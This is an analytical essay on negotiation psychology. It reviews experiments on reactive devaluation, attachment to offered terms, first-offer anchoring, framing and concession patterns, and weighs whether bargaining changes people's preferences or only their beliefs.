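Taking an opponent's support for a proposal as a bad sign is "not necessarily irrational", according to *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution. When people are unsure what a proposal is worth, other people's enthusiasm for it is useful information. They go wrong when they assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for them, an assumption negotiation researchers call a fixed-pie perception.

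Suppose the landlord offers to add the elevator to the bare flat for another €25 a month, and this would benefit them both. The tenant can safely infer from his offer that he gains something. If she assumes that his gain must be her loss, perhaps because she suspects that the elevator is always broken, she will turn down an improvement, even though she would still pay as much as before for a working elevator. The same paper reports that people can overcome the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss when they see that an agreement will be carried out only if it doesn't favor one side.

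In a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross attributed the mistrust to a more basic cause, "naive realism", which is people's belief that they see the world as it really is and that those who disagree are biased. A tenant who is certain she knows what a fair lease looks like will find it hard to believe that a landlord could honestly propose a different one. She may then look for a trick in his offer, which will make it seem worse to her than the facts about the flat justify.

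None of the surveys measured how much people should have adjusted their opinions, so their results don't show whether people devalued the proposals reasonably or excessively. Even an excessive devaluation would count as a change of belief, because a negotiator who overreacts to the source of an offer is wrong about what the offer will bring, and she could correct that error without changing what she wants.

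### Closer reading, and wanting what is withheld

An offer may also lose value because people read it more carefully. A Stanford student might have thought of the deadline plan as "total divestment in two years" while it was one idea among several. Once the university was about to adopt it, she had reason to ask who would sit on the committee and what would count as progress, and the vague terms left room for answers she wouldn't like. People may also interpret vague terms differently depending on who wrote them. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how far such differences account for reactive devaluation. A person who finds a flaw by reading closely has learned something, as the tenant did when she found out that the flat was on the fifth floor.

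In the arms survey, attributing the proposal to Reagan raised approval from 80 to 90 percent. Closer reading alone would not explain this, because it should hurt proposals from friends too. Readers would have to search an adversary's plan for flaws more eagerly than their own president's. That is plausible, but the explanation would then depend on distrust again.

Reactance is different because it would change what people want. Jack Brehm, who had run the 1956 experiment on toasters and radios, proposed in 1966 that people want something more when their freedom to have it is lost or seems threatened. By offering one plan, the university made students less likely to get the other. If Brehm was right, the other plan should then have become more attractive, even to students who had learned nothing new about either. Similarly, if a landlord offered a balcony but ruled out an elevator, the tenant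 might start to long for an elevator she had barely thought about the day before.

The divestment figures are consistent with reactance. The share of students who ranked the partial sale above the deadline plan rose from 69 to 85 percent when the university was about to adopt the deadline plan. But because the students ranked the plans against each other, the share would also have risen if they had only come to think less of the deadline plan. To find reactance, a researcher would need to have students rate each plan separately and show that the withheld plan had gained value in itself.

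Reactance is also relevant to the apparent conflict between reactive devaluation and Gimpel's attachment effect. While the landlord's offer of an elevator stands, attachment should make the tenant value the elevator more, and reactive devaluation should make her value it less. If he then withdraws the offer, attachment should make her want the elevator more because she has lost something she had begun to count on, and reactance should have the same effect because he is now withholding it. An experiment that measures her valuation only after the withdrawal therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

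### Whether acknowledging the other side helps

In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) tested the simple remedy of telling the other party that they have influenced the offer. They recruited 39 undergraduates who strongly supported legalizing marijuana. Each student talked for five minutes with a confederate who claimed to oppose legalization, then rated ten plans for it, nine of which included a concession to opponents, such as stiffer penalties for hard drugs. The experimenter secretly told the confederate which plan to propose, always one the student had just rated 4 out of 7, or "somewhat attractive".

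The confederate told 19 of the students that she had brought a different proposal but was changing it in light of what they had said. She told the other 20 that she had planned to make this proposal all along. Twelve of the 19 accepted (63 percent), compared with eight of the 20 (40 percent). The experimenter had said that a polling firm would pass the students' views to the state legislature only if the pair agreed on a plan, so students who refused gave up that chance.

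The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Even if the acknowledgment did nothing, a gap that large between two such small groups would turn up about one time in seven. By chance, the students who received the acknowledgment had started out more strongly in favor of legalization. After adjusting for this, Ward and colleagues found a difference in acceptance that would rarely arise by luck (p = 0.0075).

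Students who heard the acknowledgment did not rate the plan as significantly more attractive than the others did. They liked the confederate more (5.68 versus 5.10 on the seven-point scale) and tended to think that she had conceded more. Ward and colleagues' analysis suggests that liking her explained part of the difference in acceptance. However, students rated how much they liked her after they had decided, so some may have liked her more because they had just reached an agreement.

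The acknowledgment seems to have made people more willing to accept the plan without making them value it more. That is useful to a negotiator, and it is consistent with people valuing the terms as before but wanting to return a courtesy. However, the unchanged ratings are not strong evidence that valuations stayed the same. The students had rated the plan a 4 only minutes earlier, and Ward and colleagues say a large shift would have been surprising.

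The experiment also did not show that acknowledgment reduces reactive devaluation, because the students did not rate the offered plan again alongside a similar plan that nobody had offered. Nor did refusing the plan prove that a student had come to dislike it, since anyone who refused could make a counterproposal and some may have hoped for better terms. One detail counts against a strong version of reactance. The confederate who gave the acknowledgment also mentioned a proposal that she was now withholding. If students want what is withheld, they should have been less willing to settle for the substitute, but more of them accepted it.

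Another remedy is to have a neutral party make the proposal. The arms survey gives this some support, since the analysts' version did almost as well as Reagan's. But Bland and Ross, drawing on their work with peace activists and community leaders in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, warn that a weaker party is likely to respond coolly to an offer arranged by a powerful outsider, even if the offer would improve its position. They warn of the same reaction to one-sided concessions from the stronger party. They think such offers can be humiliating in a way that a list of the terms wouldn't show.

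### How often others have found it

Reactive devaluation is well known but less well tested. The original paper by Stillinger and her colleagues was under review at a journal in 1991, but later writers cite it as an unpublished manuscript and take its figures from Ross. Direct replications of the arms and divestment surveys are hard to find. The Israeli studies come closest, and Ross co-wrote them.

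In *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, the legal scholars Korobkin and Guthrie (1994) ran nine experiments with nearly 450 people on whether litigants accept a settlement or go to court. One group of these experiments was an independent test of reactive devaluation. They concluded that considerations other than getting the most value can affect the decision. That conclusion also rests on their work on framing and on people's desire for fairness, so it can't confirm reactive devaluation in particular.

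A decisive test would need an offer that participants could see was uninformative. For example, a tenant might inspect two flats and privately rate the lease for each, then watch the landlord draw one of the leases from a hat and offer it to her. She could learn nothing about his costs or intentions from the draw. If she then rated the drawn lease lower, or the other one higher, a change in her preferences would be a much better explanation than distrust. The published surveys did not separate the offer from what it implied, so their large percentages are mostly evidence about what people infer from an adversary's proposal.

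## Negotiation experiments that measured preference change

The arms and divestment surveys asked people to judge other people's proposals. Negotiators also make their own proposals, and they may change their minds about those too. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross looked for both kinds of change. They had pairs of participants negotiate a student loan face to face, one playing a student and the other a financial aid officer, and repeatedly asked them what they thought of the possible deals.

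### Rating every deal in every round

The loan contract had three issues. As Gimpel describes the procedure, in each round both negotiators wrote down an offer at the same time, and each rated the desirability of every possible agreement. They then had two and a half minutes to argue and explain. A pair reached agreement when both wrote down the same offer.

Participants rated every possible agreement, so the researchers could compare the loans that somebody had proposed with the loans that nobody had. If participants had simply rated more generously as they warmed to each other, ratings of the unproposed loans should have risen too.

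Dissonance theory predicts that people will like a loan more after proposing it. Reactance theory predicts that they will like a loan less if the other side proposes it, because they feel pressured to accept. Participants did like loans more after offering or accepting them. According to Gimpel, this tendency was stronger for a loan that became the final agreement. The officers came to think less of the proposals they received, but the students did not.

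Gimpel calls the evidence for devaluation inconclusive, which seems fair. Lending may differ from borrowing, but a weak effect present in both roles could also be statistically significant in only one of them by chance. Showing that the roles differ requires comparing the officers' shift with the students' shift directly. Even if the difference is real, it may arise because the two roles learn different things from an offer, without either changing what they want. An officer can assume that a student's proposal asks for easier terms than usual, while a student may take an officer's proposal as a sign of what the college normally allows.

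Curhan, Neale and Ross also varied what happened before the first offers. Some participants rated the proposals in advance, and some had a brief discussion with their counterpart. These manipulations affected the shifts in valuation, how often pairs agreed, and how satisfied people were after settling.

The obvious way to measure preference change is to have people rate the proposals before they bargain, but the rating itself may affect how far their valuations later move. Omitting that step creates a different problem. Participants who did not rate the loans in advance had already written down an offer by the time they first rated anything, so their earliest ratings may already include some extra liking for that offer.

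The participants were also playing roles, and none of them would have to repay the loan, so they had to work out during the session how much each term mattered. This gave them room to form preferences, but it probably also made their valuations easier to change than those of a real student who has spent a month on her budget.

### Whether people really came to like their own offers more

Participants chose which loans to offer, so the flaw that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's toaster experiment could affect this result too. A participant may offer a loan that she liked all along but happened to underrate at first. She will then tend to rate it higher the second time, even though she likes it no more than before.

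However, the flaw doesn't inflate every comparison. Let v be the participant's fixed liking for a loan, and let her two ratings be r₁ = v + e₁ and r₂ = v + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are random errors that average zero. If the second error has nothing to do with which loan she offered, the average change for offered loans is

$$E[r_2-r_1\mid\text{offered}]=-E[e_1\mid\text{offered}]$$

If she chooses which loan to offer only by how much she truly likes it, e₁ averages zero among the loans she offers, and the researcher will see no change. If she offers a loan partly because she has just overrated it, e₁ tends to be positive and her later ratings will fall. The false rise appears when the researcher matches loans on their first rating or adjusts for that rating statistically. Either step would be natural in a study where the loans differ in popularity at the start.

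So the free-choice artefact could have exaggerated the result, hidden part of it or not affected it, depending on the comparison. The experiment was published six years before Chen and Risen's proof and let people choose their own offers, so it lacks the safeguards that later studies of choice adopted. The finding about accepted loans has the same weakness, because people tend to accept what they like. Accepting a loan may also change what a participant means by "desirable". By the end she knows more about what the other side will agree to, and she may rate a loan highly because it is the best she could get.

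Curhan and a colleague later ran two experiments to separate the effect of choosing an opening offer from the effect of justifying it. Choosing an offer raised people's valuation of it, and justifying the choice raised it further. The extra rise is harder to attribute to the artefact, which affects people who choose an offer whether or not they justify it. The rise is also plausible, because a negotiator who has just spent two minutes explaining why a loan is reasonable has been listing its good points and may have persuaded herself.

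Gimpel points out that his attachment effect, like dissonance, predicts a rise in valuation, since a person who has proposed a contract may begin to expect it, and will expect it even more once the other side agrees. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a computer choose some of the offers sent in a participant's name. Dissonance would predict no rise for those offers, because she would have no decision of her own to defend. But she might still come to expect the terms, and then attachment should raise her valuation.

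### Asking only after the bargaining

Gimpel did not ask for ratings before bargaining. If a student tells an experimenter beforehand that an elevator is worth €40 a month to him, he may say €40 when asked again afterwards because he remembers his first answer, which would hide a real change. Or he may take the repeated question as a hint that his answer should have changed. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids both problems because nobody has to answer twice.

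The drawback of comparing groups is that people vary a lot in how much they want a balcony, and this variation can easily hide an effect unless the groups are large. A researcher who asks each person twice can subtract the variation.

Gimpel compares the attachment that he expected offers to create with "auction fever", in which bidders go past the limit they had set for themselves. A bidder who has held the highest bid for a long time may come to think of the item as almost hers, and when somebody outbids her she pays more to get it back. (Attachment is only one of several explanations that researchers have proposed for auction fever.)

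Gimpel recruited students from an undergraduate business class at the University of Karlsruhe in April 2005. They logged in from home, read two pages of instructions, filled in a questionnaire and then negotiated a lease with a computer program that played the landlord. The program worked through a list of offers that Gimpel had written in advance. It accepted a student's offer only if that offer was at least as good for the landlord, on every issue, as an offer the program had already made or was about to make.

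There were four versions of the landlord. One included an elevator in every offer, and another never did. Both varied the rent and the balcony at random, with a slight tendency toward better terms over time. Of the other two, one always offered a balcony and one never did, and both varied the rent and the elevator.

Each side could make up to six offers. If they had not agreed by then, an arbitrator imposed a lease. A second landlord then stepped in with a new offer, which was always strictly better than the arbitrator's. Gimpel used this second landlord to bring students with different histories to the same contract. Finally, he asked each student what monthly rent would make the same flat without the elevator exactly as good as the contract, and then what rent would do so for the flat without the balcony. The rent reductions are the students' willingness to accept (WTA) the loss of each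 amenity. The averages, in euros a month, were:

| The first landlord's offers | Students | WTA for losing the elevator | WTA for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an elevator | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never an elevator | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen an elevator in every offer wanted €12.90 off the rent to give it up, compared with €4.90 for students who could never get one from the first landlord. For the balcony, the figures were €31.30 and €3.90. Gimpel had predicted both differences, and both were significant at the 5 percent level. He had also predicted no difference for the amenity that both landlords in a comparison treated the same way, and those differences were not significant.

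The simple endowment effect can't explain this, because the groups Gimpel compared were giving up the same amenity from the same contract, so having it should have raised its value equally in each group. Reactance doesn't fit either, since students whose landlord had refused them an elevator should have wanted it more, but they asked for less to give it up than students who had been offered one. The kind of suspicion that might explain the divestment survey also doesn't fit. A landlord who includes an elevator in every offer can presumably provide it cheaply, and if students had concluded that a cheap elevator was a poor one, those he offered it to should have valued it less.

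The result could still be explained by information. Students who saw an elevator in every offer may have concluded that flats of this sort normally have one. When asked what discount would make them indifferent to lacking an elevator, they may well have given the discount that seemed fair rather than what the elevator was worth to them, and a flat that lacks a normal amenity seems to deserve a bigger discount. In that case, the offers would have changed students' beliefs about the housing market but not their taste for elevators.

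### How much forty-two students can show

Of the 47 students who logged in, four gave up partway through, and Gimpel discarded one more for using the browser's back and forward buttons. That left 42 students in four groups, the smallest of which had seven people. If one of those seven had asked for €100 more, the group's average would have risen by about €14.

The elevator figures for the balcony groups show how unstable such averages are. Both of those landlords varied the elevator at random, so attachment should not have made the two groups value it differently. Yet their averages were €28.50 and €15.20. Gimpel reports that this €13.30 gap was not significant, but it is larger than the €8 gap between the two elevator groups that supported his hypothesis. The comparison across all four groups also fits his hypothesis poorly, because students who could get an elevator only some of the time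 should have become less attached to it than students who saw one in every offer, but on average they wanted more for giving it up.

Chance can explain this. Suppose students' valuations of an elevator have a standard deviation of €15. The difference between the averages of a group of seven and a group of eight then has a standard error of

$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{8}}\approx 7.8$$

so an accidental gap of €8 would be ordinary, and one of €13 would not be very surprising. The same calculation means that the lack of a significant difference on the amenity the landlords treated alike is weak evidence that no difference existed.

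Extreme answers affect Gimpel's statistical tests less than they affect the averages, because the tests sort the answers into classes and use their ranks. A student who demands an enormous discount counts only as having a high answer. But Gimpel used one-sided tests for his two main predictions. These tests count only differences in the direction he expected, so a result that just reaches the 5 percent level would reach only about the 10 percent level in a two-sided test. One-sided tests are defensible when a theory clearly predicts the direction, but they are harder to justify here, since reactance predicted the opposite direction and Gimpel would presumably have found a result in that direction interesting.

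On the other hand, the elevator and balcony comparisons used different students. If offers had no effect, the chance that both comparisons would pass a 5 percent test in the predicted direction is about 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. This is the best argument for taking the experiment seriously despite its small size. It supports the claim that the offers had some effect in the predicted direction, but gives very little information about how large the effect is. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a landlord can multiply the value of a balcony by eight just by mentioning it often, which nobody should rely on. Maniadis, Tufano and List's warning about striking first findings from small studies applies here as much as it does to the finding that prices follow social security numbers.

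Students' answers had no effect on their chances in the €50 lottery, and Gimpel lists the lack of a reward tied to those answers among the experiment's limitations. He argues that they were motivated anyway. The quickest way to qualify for the lottery was to accept the landlord's first offer, but no student did, and only one accepted the second. This is decent evidence that they took the bargaining seriously, but weaker evidence that they took the two questions at the end seriously, since they could save themselves some thought by answering carelessly and lose nothing. Gimpel's article *Loss Aversion and Reference-Dependent Preferences in Multi-Attribute Negotiations* (2007) appeared in *Group Decision and Negotiation*.

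A plan for a follow-up, *Endogenous Preferences in Negotiations*, proposed running some negotiations with assigned cash values and others without. It also proposed asking participants how much they would accept to lose ground on an issue and how much they would pay to gain ground on it. Asking both questions would help locate the reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. If she would demand much more to give up a little of something than she would pay to get a little more of it, that level is probably close to what she has now.

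In the laboratory experiment that Gimpel reports in his 2007 book, participants' rewards depended on what they chose. Students negotiated with one software agent, received an offer from another, and then chose between offers from a third. Gimpel could therefore observe which product they picked, whereas the internet experiment had relied on a price its participants stated for an imaginary flat. He found that a model with attachment fitted the students' behaviour better than a conventional model with fixed preferences, and he used the data to estimate how far a single offer moves a reference point.

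This makes it much harder to dismiss the internet result as idle answers to a hypothetical question. Still, the same researcher designed both experiments to look for the same effect, and software made the offers in both. A sceptic's replication would add more than a third experiment by the same researcher. *Concession patterns in dyadic negotiations*, a later study of a related question, gives some reason for caution. In its preregistered experiments, negotiators who had made larger concessions became more assertive afterwards when bargaining over a single issue, as loss aversion would predict, but not when bargaining over several.

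Gimpel's internet experiment also doesn't show how long the change lasts, because he asked for the students' valuations in the same session as the bargaining. He suggests that if people's original preferences return after a while, a computer system that helps them negotiate should wait a considerable time before proposing improvements to a deal they have made. If the tenant's attachment to the elevator fades within a week, she will spend the rest of the year paying for something she wanted only while she was bargaining.

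### How far one offer moves the reference point

Attachment requires offers to shift reference points, and the psychologists Henrik Kristensen and Tommy Gärling studied that step separately. In experiments they published in 1997, which Gimpel describes, participants imagined buying a condominium and bargained only over its price. The researchers gave them a reservation price and varied the seller's initial offer. Buyers could have judged a price as a gain or a loss relative to either number. They most often used the seller's initial offer as their reference point, although the market price also mattered in some settings.

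Kristensen and Gärling assumed that a person uses one reference point at a time, so they had trouble explaining why more than one number seemed to influence buyers. They suggested that buyers might switch reference points during the negotiation, or that the results averaged over people who used different ones. If half the buyers use €100,000 as their reference point and half use €120,000, the average may suggest a reference point of €110,000, even though no buyer uses it. Gimpel thinks that an individual buyer's reference point can fall between such numbers, because buyers combine several pieces of information into an expectation about the final price and give more weight to what they find reliable. He bases this partly on research by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein, who found that people adapt gradually to owning something and that some attachment remains after they lose it.

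In a later paper (2000), Kristensen and Gärling reported that buyers' reference points adapt during a negotiation. This gives Gimpel's argument some support, but it does not show that preferences change. A new reference point can make €110,000 feel like a bargain or an insult to a buyer, and it may affect whether she buys at all, but when price is the only issue, she still prefers €105,000 to €110,000. To observe a change in trade-offs, a researcher needs at least two issues, such as rent and an elevator, and the condominium experiments had only one.

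### Whether a lease can lose value while its elevator gains

The surveys about an adversary's plan and the loan experiment with officers suggest that a proposal loses value when the other side makes it. But Gimpel's students put a higher value on what the other side had offered. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel (2005) says that negotiators become attached to the terms of an offer one issue at a time, and then devalue any proposal that falls short on even one of them. If so, valuing one term more can make a whole proposal less attractive when it falls short on that term.

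In the lease example, suppose the landlord has repeatedly offered the flat with an elevator and no balcony at €500, which scores 40 under the tenant's original utility function. He now offers the flat without the elevator at €440, which scores 60 under the same function. But she has come to count on the elevator and weighs its loss at twice the usual amount. She loses 2 × 40 = 80 and gains 60 from the lower rent, so the new lease seems worse to her by 20, and she turns it down. She does this because she now values the elevator more, although to an observer she seems to dislike whatever the landlord proposes.

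The same mechanism can prevent a deal that both sides would have liked. The balcony costs the landlord €45 a month and is worth €30 to the tenant. If he has offered it by mistake, he could take it back and lower the rent by €35, which would leave them both better off. But if she has grown attached to it and now wants €60 to give it up, no rent cut will suit them both. Gimpel therefore advises negotiators not to let the other side get used to something the negotiators may later want to trade away.

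This resolves only part of the conflict. It explains why a person might think less of a new proposal that lacks something an earlier one contained, but not why people in the surveys devalued the proposal that was on offer. If the tenant's utility function is additive and the only change is that she values the elevator more, every lease with an elevator must be worth more to her, including the one the landlord has just offered. For that lease to lose value, something else has to change. For example, she might begin to suspect that the elevator is always out of order, or dislike the thought of giving in to the landlord.

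The two lines of research also measured different things, which could produce opposite results even for the same lease. Participants in reactive devaluation studies rate how good a proposal is, while Gimpel asked people how much they would need in exchange for losing part of what they had. Before the landlord mentions an elevator, the tenant doesn't expect one, and she would count getting it as a gain of 40. After several offers that include it, she expects it, so having it counts as 0 and losing it counts as −80. If she rates a lease by how it compares with what she expects, she will rate the one with the elevator lower than before. But the difference between having the elevator and not having it has grown from 40 to 80, so she will also demand more to give it up.

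On this account, a single shift in her reference point lowers the lease's rating and raises the elevator's price, without any distrust of the landlord. The account might help explain why Stanford students thought less of the university's divestment plan once it was official. It doesn't explain why Americans preferred an arms plan from Reagan to the same plan from Gorbachev, since only the source differed. Distrust remains the better explanation there. Attachment was easier to find in Gimpel's experiments, perhaps partly because a student has less reason to distrust a program than a Soviet leader.

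The design of the student loan experiment would allow a direct test, because its participants rated every possible agreement in every round. A researcher can compare a participant's ratings of loans that differ in only one term to work out how much that term contributes. She could then assign the offers at random and check whether an officer who rates a student's proposal lower than before has also begun to put more weight on the terms it contains.

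## Experiments on first offers, framing and concessions

Few researchers have asked negotiators to rate every possible deal, as Curhan, Neale and Ross did with the student loan. Most vary one feature of the exchange, such as who makes the first offer or how quickly the other side concedes, and record what people offer, what they settle for and how satisfied they are. These experiments leave little doubt that how people bargain affects the deals they reach. But a tenant who agrees on Friday to a rent she refused on Monday may not have changed her preferences. She may have been bluffing on Monday, learned something about the flat since, or given up hope of a better offer.

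### First offers and final prices

In all three experiments in Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001), whichever side made the first offer got the better price. Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy reused one of the scenarios, the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, in *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion* (2011), with pairs who bargained by email. The buyer could build a new plant for 25 million shekels, and the seller could sell the old one for parts for 17 million, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. When the first offer contained only a price, the average final price was 24.4 million if the seller had made the offer and 19.9 million if the buyer had.

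A change in the buyer's preferences probably doesn't explain this gap. Her instructions fix the most the plant can be worth to her, and she would rather pay less whoever makes the first offer. The first offer probably changes her estimate of the lowest price the seller will accept. Galinsky and Mussweiler's other main finding supports this. The advantage of going first disappeared when the person receiving the offer thought about the other side's alternatives or reservation price. If a high offer had made the buyer want the plant more, thinking about its scrap value to the seller should not have removed the effect.

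In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, people who made the first offer did 0.42 standard deviations better than those who didn't, and people who made an ambitious first offer did 1.14 standard deviations better than those who made a moderate one. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, the first figure means that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60 percent of negotiations.

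That estimate is probably too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Some of the methods Petrowsky and colleagues used to correct for this left almost no advantage in going first. One gave a figure of 0.10 standard deviations, at which the first mover would come out ahead only about 53 percent of the time. The advantage of an ambitious offer held up better. Two methods reduced it, to 0.32 and 0.56, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

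The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports Max Bazerman's objection that researchers have sometimes left out negotiations that fail, which makes aggressive first offers look better than they are. Petrowsky and colleagues did find that ambitious offers led to fewer deals, although only seven studies had measured this.

About three-quarters of the results on prices came from negotiations over a single issue, which can't show a change in how people trade one issue against another. Negotiations with three or more issues are more like the tenant's lease, and the effect in those was smaller (0.71 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for a single issue). Even in those negotiations, getting worse terms after an ambitious offer doesn't show that the tenant now values those terms more.

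### Whether a high price makes a buyer think of the merits

Galinsky offers another explanation, which suggests how first offers might change preferences. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, he writes that a high number directs attention to an item's good features and a low number to its flaws. Estate agents who see a high list price think of the spacious rooms, while those who see a low one think of the old furnace. Psychologists call this selective accessibility. A high price may only lead an estate agent to misjudge the market, but it may make a tenant want the flat more. Unlike an arbitrary anchor such as a social security number, a high price can also seem to need an explanation, which the tenant can find in the flat's good features.

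Petrowsky and colleagues tested this account in two experiments with 2,121 people, all of whom played buyers. In the first, the buyers could pay up to $25 million for the pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. In the second, they bargained over several issues in the sale of a café. Higher opening offers led to higher counteroffers in both experiments. The buyers then answered questions about what they had been thinking, including whether the first offer had made them think of the plant's benefits.

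Buyers who thought more about the benefits made higher counteroffers. But buyers who received a higher first offer said they had thought *less* about the benefits, so this process should have lowered their counteroffers. According to the paper's abstract, selective accessibility drove the effect on counteroffers, but that is hard to reconcile with this result. Of the three mechanisms that Petrowsky and colleagues expected to help the seller, only one worked as predicted: buyers who received a higher offer thought the seller was in a more powerful position. A buyer with a fixed utility function may well act on that belief about the seller.

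The experiments do not rule out Galinsky's account. The buyers answered the questions after they had finished bargaining, and people may not notice what they are paying attention to. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that buyers may have been too angry about the highest offers to dwell on the plant's good points. In a calmer negotiation, a moderately high price might still draw buyers' attention to those points.

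Buyers who received higher offers were angrier, and angrier buyers thought a deal less likely. Suppose an opening demand of $36 million annoys a buyer so much that she later refuses a price of $24 million, even though building her own plant would cost $25 million. If she isn't bluffing or waiting for a better price, she values the same terms less because of how the seller arrived at them. The experiments cannot show that this happened, because a buyer with a limit of $25 million has good reason to expect a breakdown when the seller asks for $36 million, whether or not she is angry.

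### Arguments that backfire

Sellers often give reasons for their price. In a pilot study by Maaravi and colleagues, 72 percent of the students who sent a first offer for an apartment added arguments without being asked. The researchers suspected this was a mistake, because people who notice someone is trying to persuade them look for reasons to disagree.

In their first full experiment, 202 people considered buying an apartment as an investment. They read about its advantages and drawbacks, did a word puzzle, and then received an offer to sell at $190,000. Half of the offers also described the apartment as unique, in a renovated building with an elevator and a nice park nearby. Among buyers who could still see the original description of the apartment, these arguments lowered the average counteroffer from $147,279 to $139,737. Among buyers who could no longer see it, and so had more trouble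 finding objections, they raised the average from $136,867 to $145,429. Both differences were close to the usual threshold for significance, but the evidence that the two effects differed from each other was stronger.

The researchers found a similar pattern when the seller said only that his price was fair. Buyers facing a demand of $182,000 offered about $10,000 less if he had said so, while the claim made no significant difference to those facing a more reasonable $132,000. In the email negotiations over the pharmaceutical plant, adding arguments nearly eliminated the benefit of going first. The average price was 22.1 million shekels when the seller opened with an argument and 21.5 million when the buyer did. (These averages leave out the 13 of 56 pairs who did not reach a deal.)

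The apartment experiment is unusual because the seller's argument gave buyers no new facts. They already knew about the elevator and the park, and the price was the same with or without the argument. The argument therefore fits Malhotra and Bazerman's definition of psychological influence, although it sometimes worked against the seller. If reminding buyers of the elevator made them think of the missing parking space and want the apartment less, that would be a constructed preference, because reconsidering the same facts would have changed their valuation.

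But Maaravi and colleagues measured counteroffers, which are bargaining tactics. A buyer who has just thought of the parking problem has a better excuse for offering $140,000, even if she would still pay $155,000. The buyers had also been told to treat the apartment as an investment, so a lower valuation could simply be a lower estimate of its market price. The result suggests that arguments may change how people value the same terms, but to show this, the researchers would have had to ask the buyers for a private, final choice between this apartment and the similar one available for $160,000.

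### The same deal as a gain or a loss

There is better evidence that how an outcome is described can affect how people value it. In 1985 Margaret Neale and Bazerman had people negotiate a labour contract and encouraged some to think of the possible settlements as gains and others as losses. Those who thought in terms of gains made more concessions and did better overall.

In another experiment from the same year, Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Neale set up a market in which people bought and sold refrigerators, negotiating the delivery time, the discount and the financing. Some participants had a table listing the profit from each term. Others had a table listing expenses to subtract from a gross profit of $8,000. The two tables described the same results, but people with the profit table completed more deals.

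Kahneman and Tversky's work on risk suggests why. They found that people are usually cautious when choosing between gains and more willing to gamble when choosing between losses. Suppose a seller can settle now for a profit of $4,000. If she holds out, she has an even chance of ending up with $7,000 or $1,000, so the average is the same. Let her value a gain of x dollars at √x and a loss of x dollars at −√x. If she counts profits, settling is worth

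$$\sqrt{4000}\approx 63.2$$

and holding out is worth

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{7000}+\sqrt{1000}\right)\approx 57.6$$

so she settles. If she counts expenses from $8,000, settling costs her $4,000, and holding out costs her either $1,000 or $7,000. The same sums now have minus signs in front of them, and since −57.6 is better than −63.2, she holds out. Making losses count double, to allow for loss aversion, would not affect this choice, because it would double both figures.

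A fixed utility function that depends only on how much money she ends up with cannot produce both choices. The difference doesn't look like bluffing or learning either, because the tables contain the same information and she has no reason to expect different offers. She might be tempted to aim for zero when shown a table of expenses, but that would also be an effect of the description. This result is the hardest to reconcile with fixed valuations of the terms among the experimental results on first offers, frames and concessions.

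The frame changes the seller's willingness to take risks, but its effect is still limited. Whichever table she has, she prefers a guaranteed $5,000 to a guaranteed $4,000, and nothing suggests that she values quick delivery differently relative to a discount. Willingness to take risks matters a great deal in bargaining, because almost every refusal is a gamble on getting something better. A record of how a person ranks finished contracts would not reveal this change.

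These experiments also assigned each person a frame at the start, so they do not show anyone's valuation changing during the talks. The other side might change it, since Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 1994 that negotiators sometimes adopt their opponent's frame. A landlord could describe €480 as €20 below the advertised rent or as €30 above what the last tenant paid, and the tenant might take more risk in the second case. To attribute that difference to framing alone, she would have to know both figures already, because otherwise his remark would also give her new information.

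Curhan and colleagues describe an experiment by Donald Conlon and Courtney Shelton Hunt in which some negotiators saw outcomes as smiling and frowning faces instead of a grid of payoffs. Those who saw faces became more emotionally involved, took longer and more often failed to agree. The faces may have changed how they valued the outcomes, but faces are also less precise than numbers, which may have made good deals harder to find.

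### When the other side gives way

The timing of a concession can affect what people think of what they are buying. In experiments that Seungwoo Kwon and Laurie Weingart published in 2004, sellers lowered their demands immediately, gradually or only after a delay. Buyers reacted best to gradual concessions. Those who received immediate concessions were the least satisfied and had the lowest opinion of what was for sale.

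The lower opinion looks like a change of preference, but suspicion could explain it, as it could explain reactive devaluation. If a seller cuts the price of a car before anyone haggles, the buyer may suspect the car has been in an accident or that nobody else wants it. Ruling this out would take an experiment in which the buyer knew the timing of the cut was random.

The size of successive concessions also affects counteroffers. *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 people, some of whom received offers with shrinking concessions, such as $1,500, $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170. They made less ambitious counteroffers than people who had seen other patterns, and they got worse deals in the study that measured final deals.

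The seller in this example has come down by $290, then $30, then $10, so a buyer who extends the pattern will guess that he has almost reached his limit. If he had come down by $110 each time, from $1,500 to $1,390, $1,280 and $1,170, she might expect his next offer to be $1,060. A buyer who would pay up to $1,200 should therefore be more willing to accept $1,170 in the first case than in the second, even though the item is worth the same to her in both.

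Tey and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Shrinking concessions changed what buyers expected the seller to offer next and led them to overestimate the lowest price he would accept. The effect was weaker when the concessions shrank too slowly or too quickly, when there were too few or too many rounds, and when buyers concentrated on the price they wanted to get. These results are compatible with a fixed utility function, because the buyers were mistaken about the seller's limit and would presumably have held out longer if they had known it.

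### Getting what one asked for

People can be unhappy with a deal because it came too easily. In *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted* (2002), Galinsky, Vanessa Seiden and colleagues found that negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer at once than when it held out for a while, and were more likely to think about how they could have done better.

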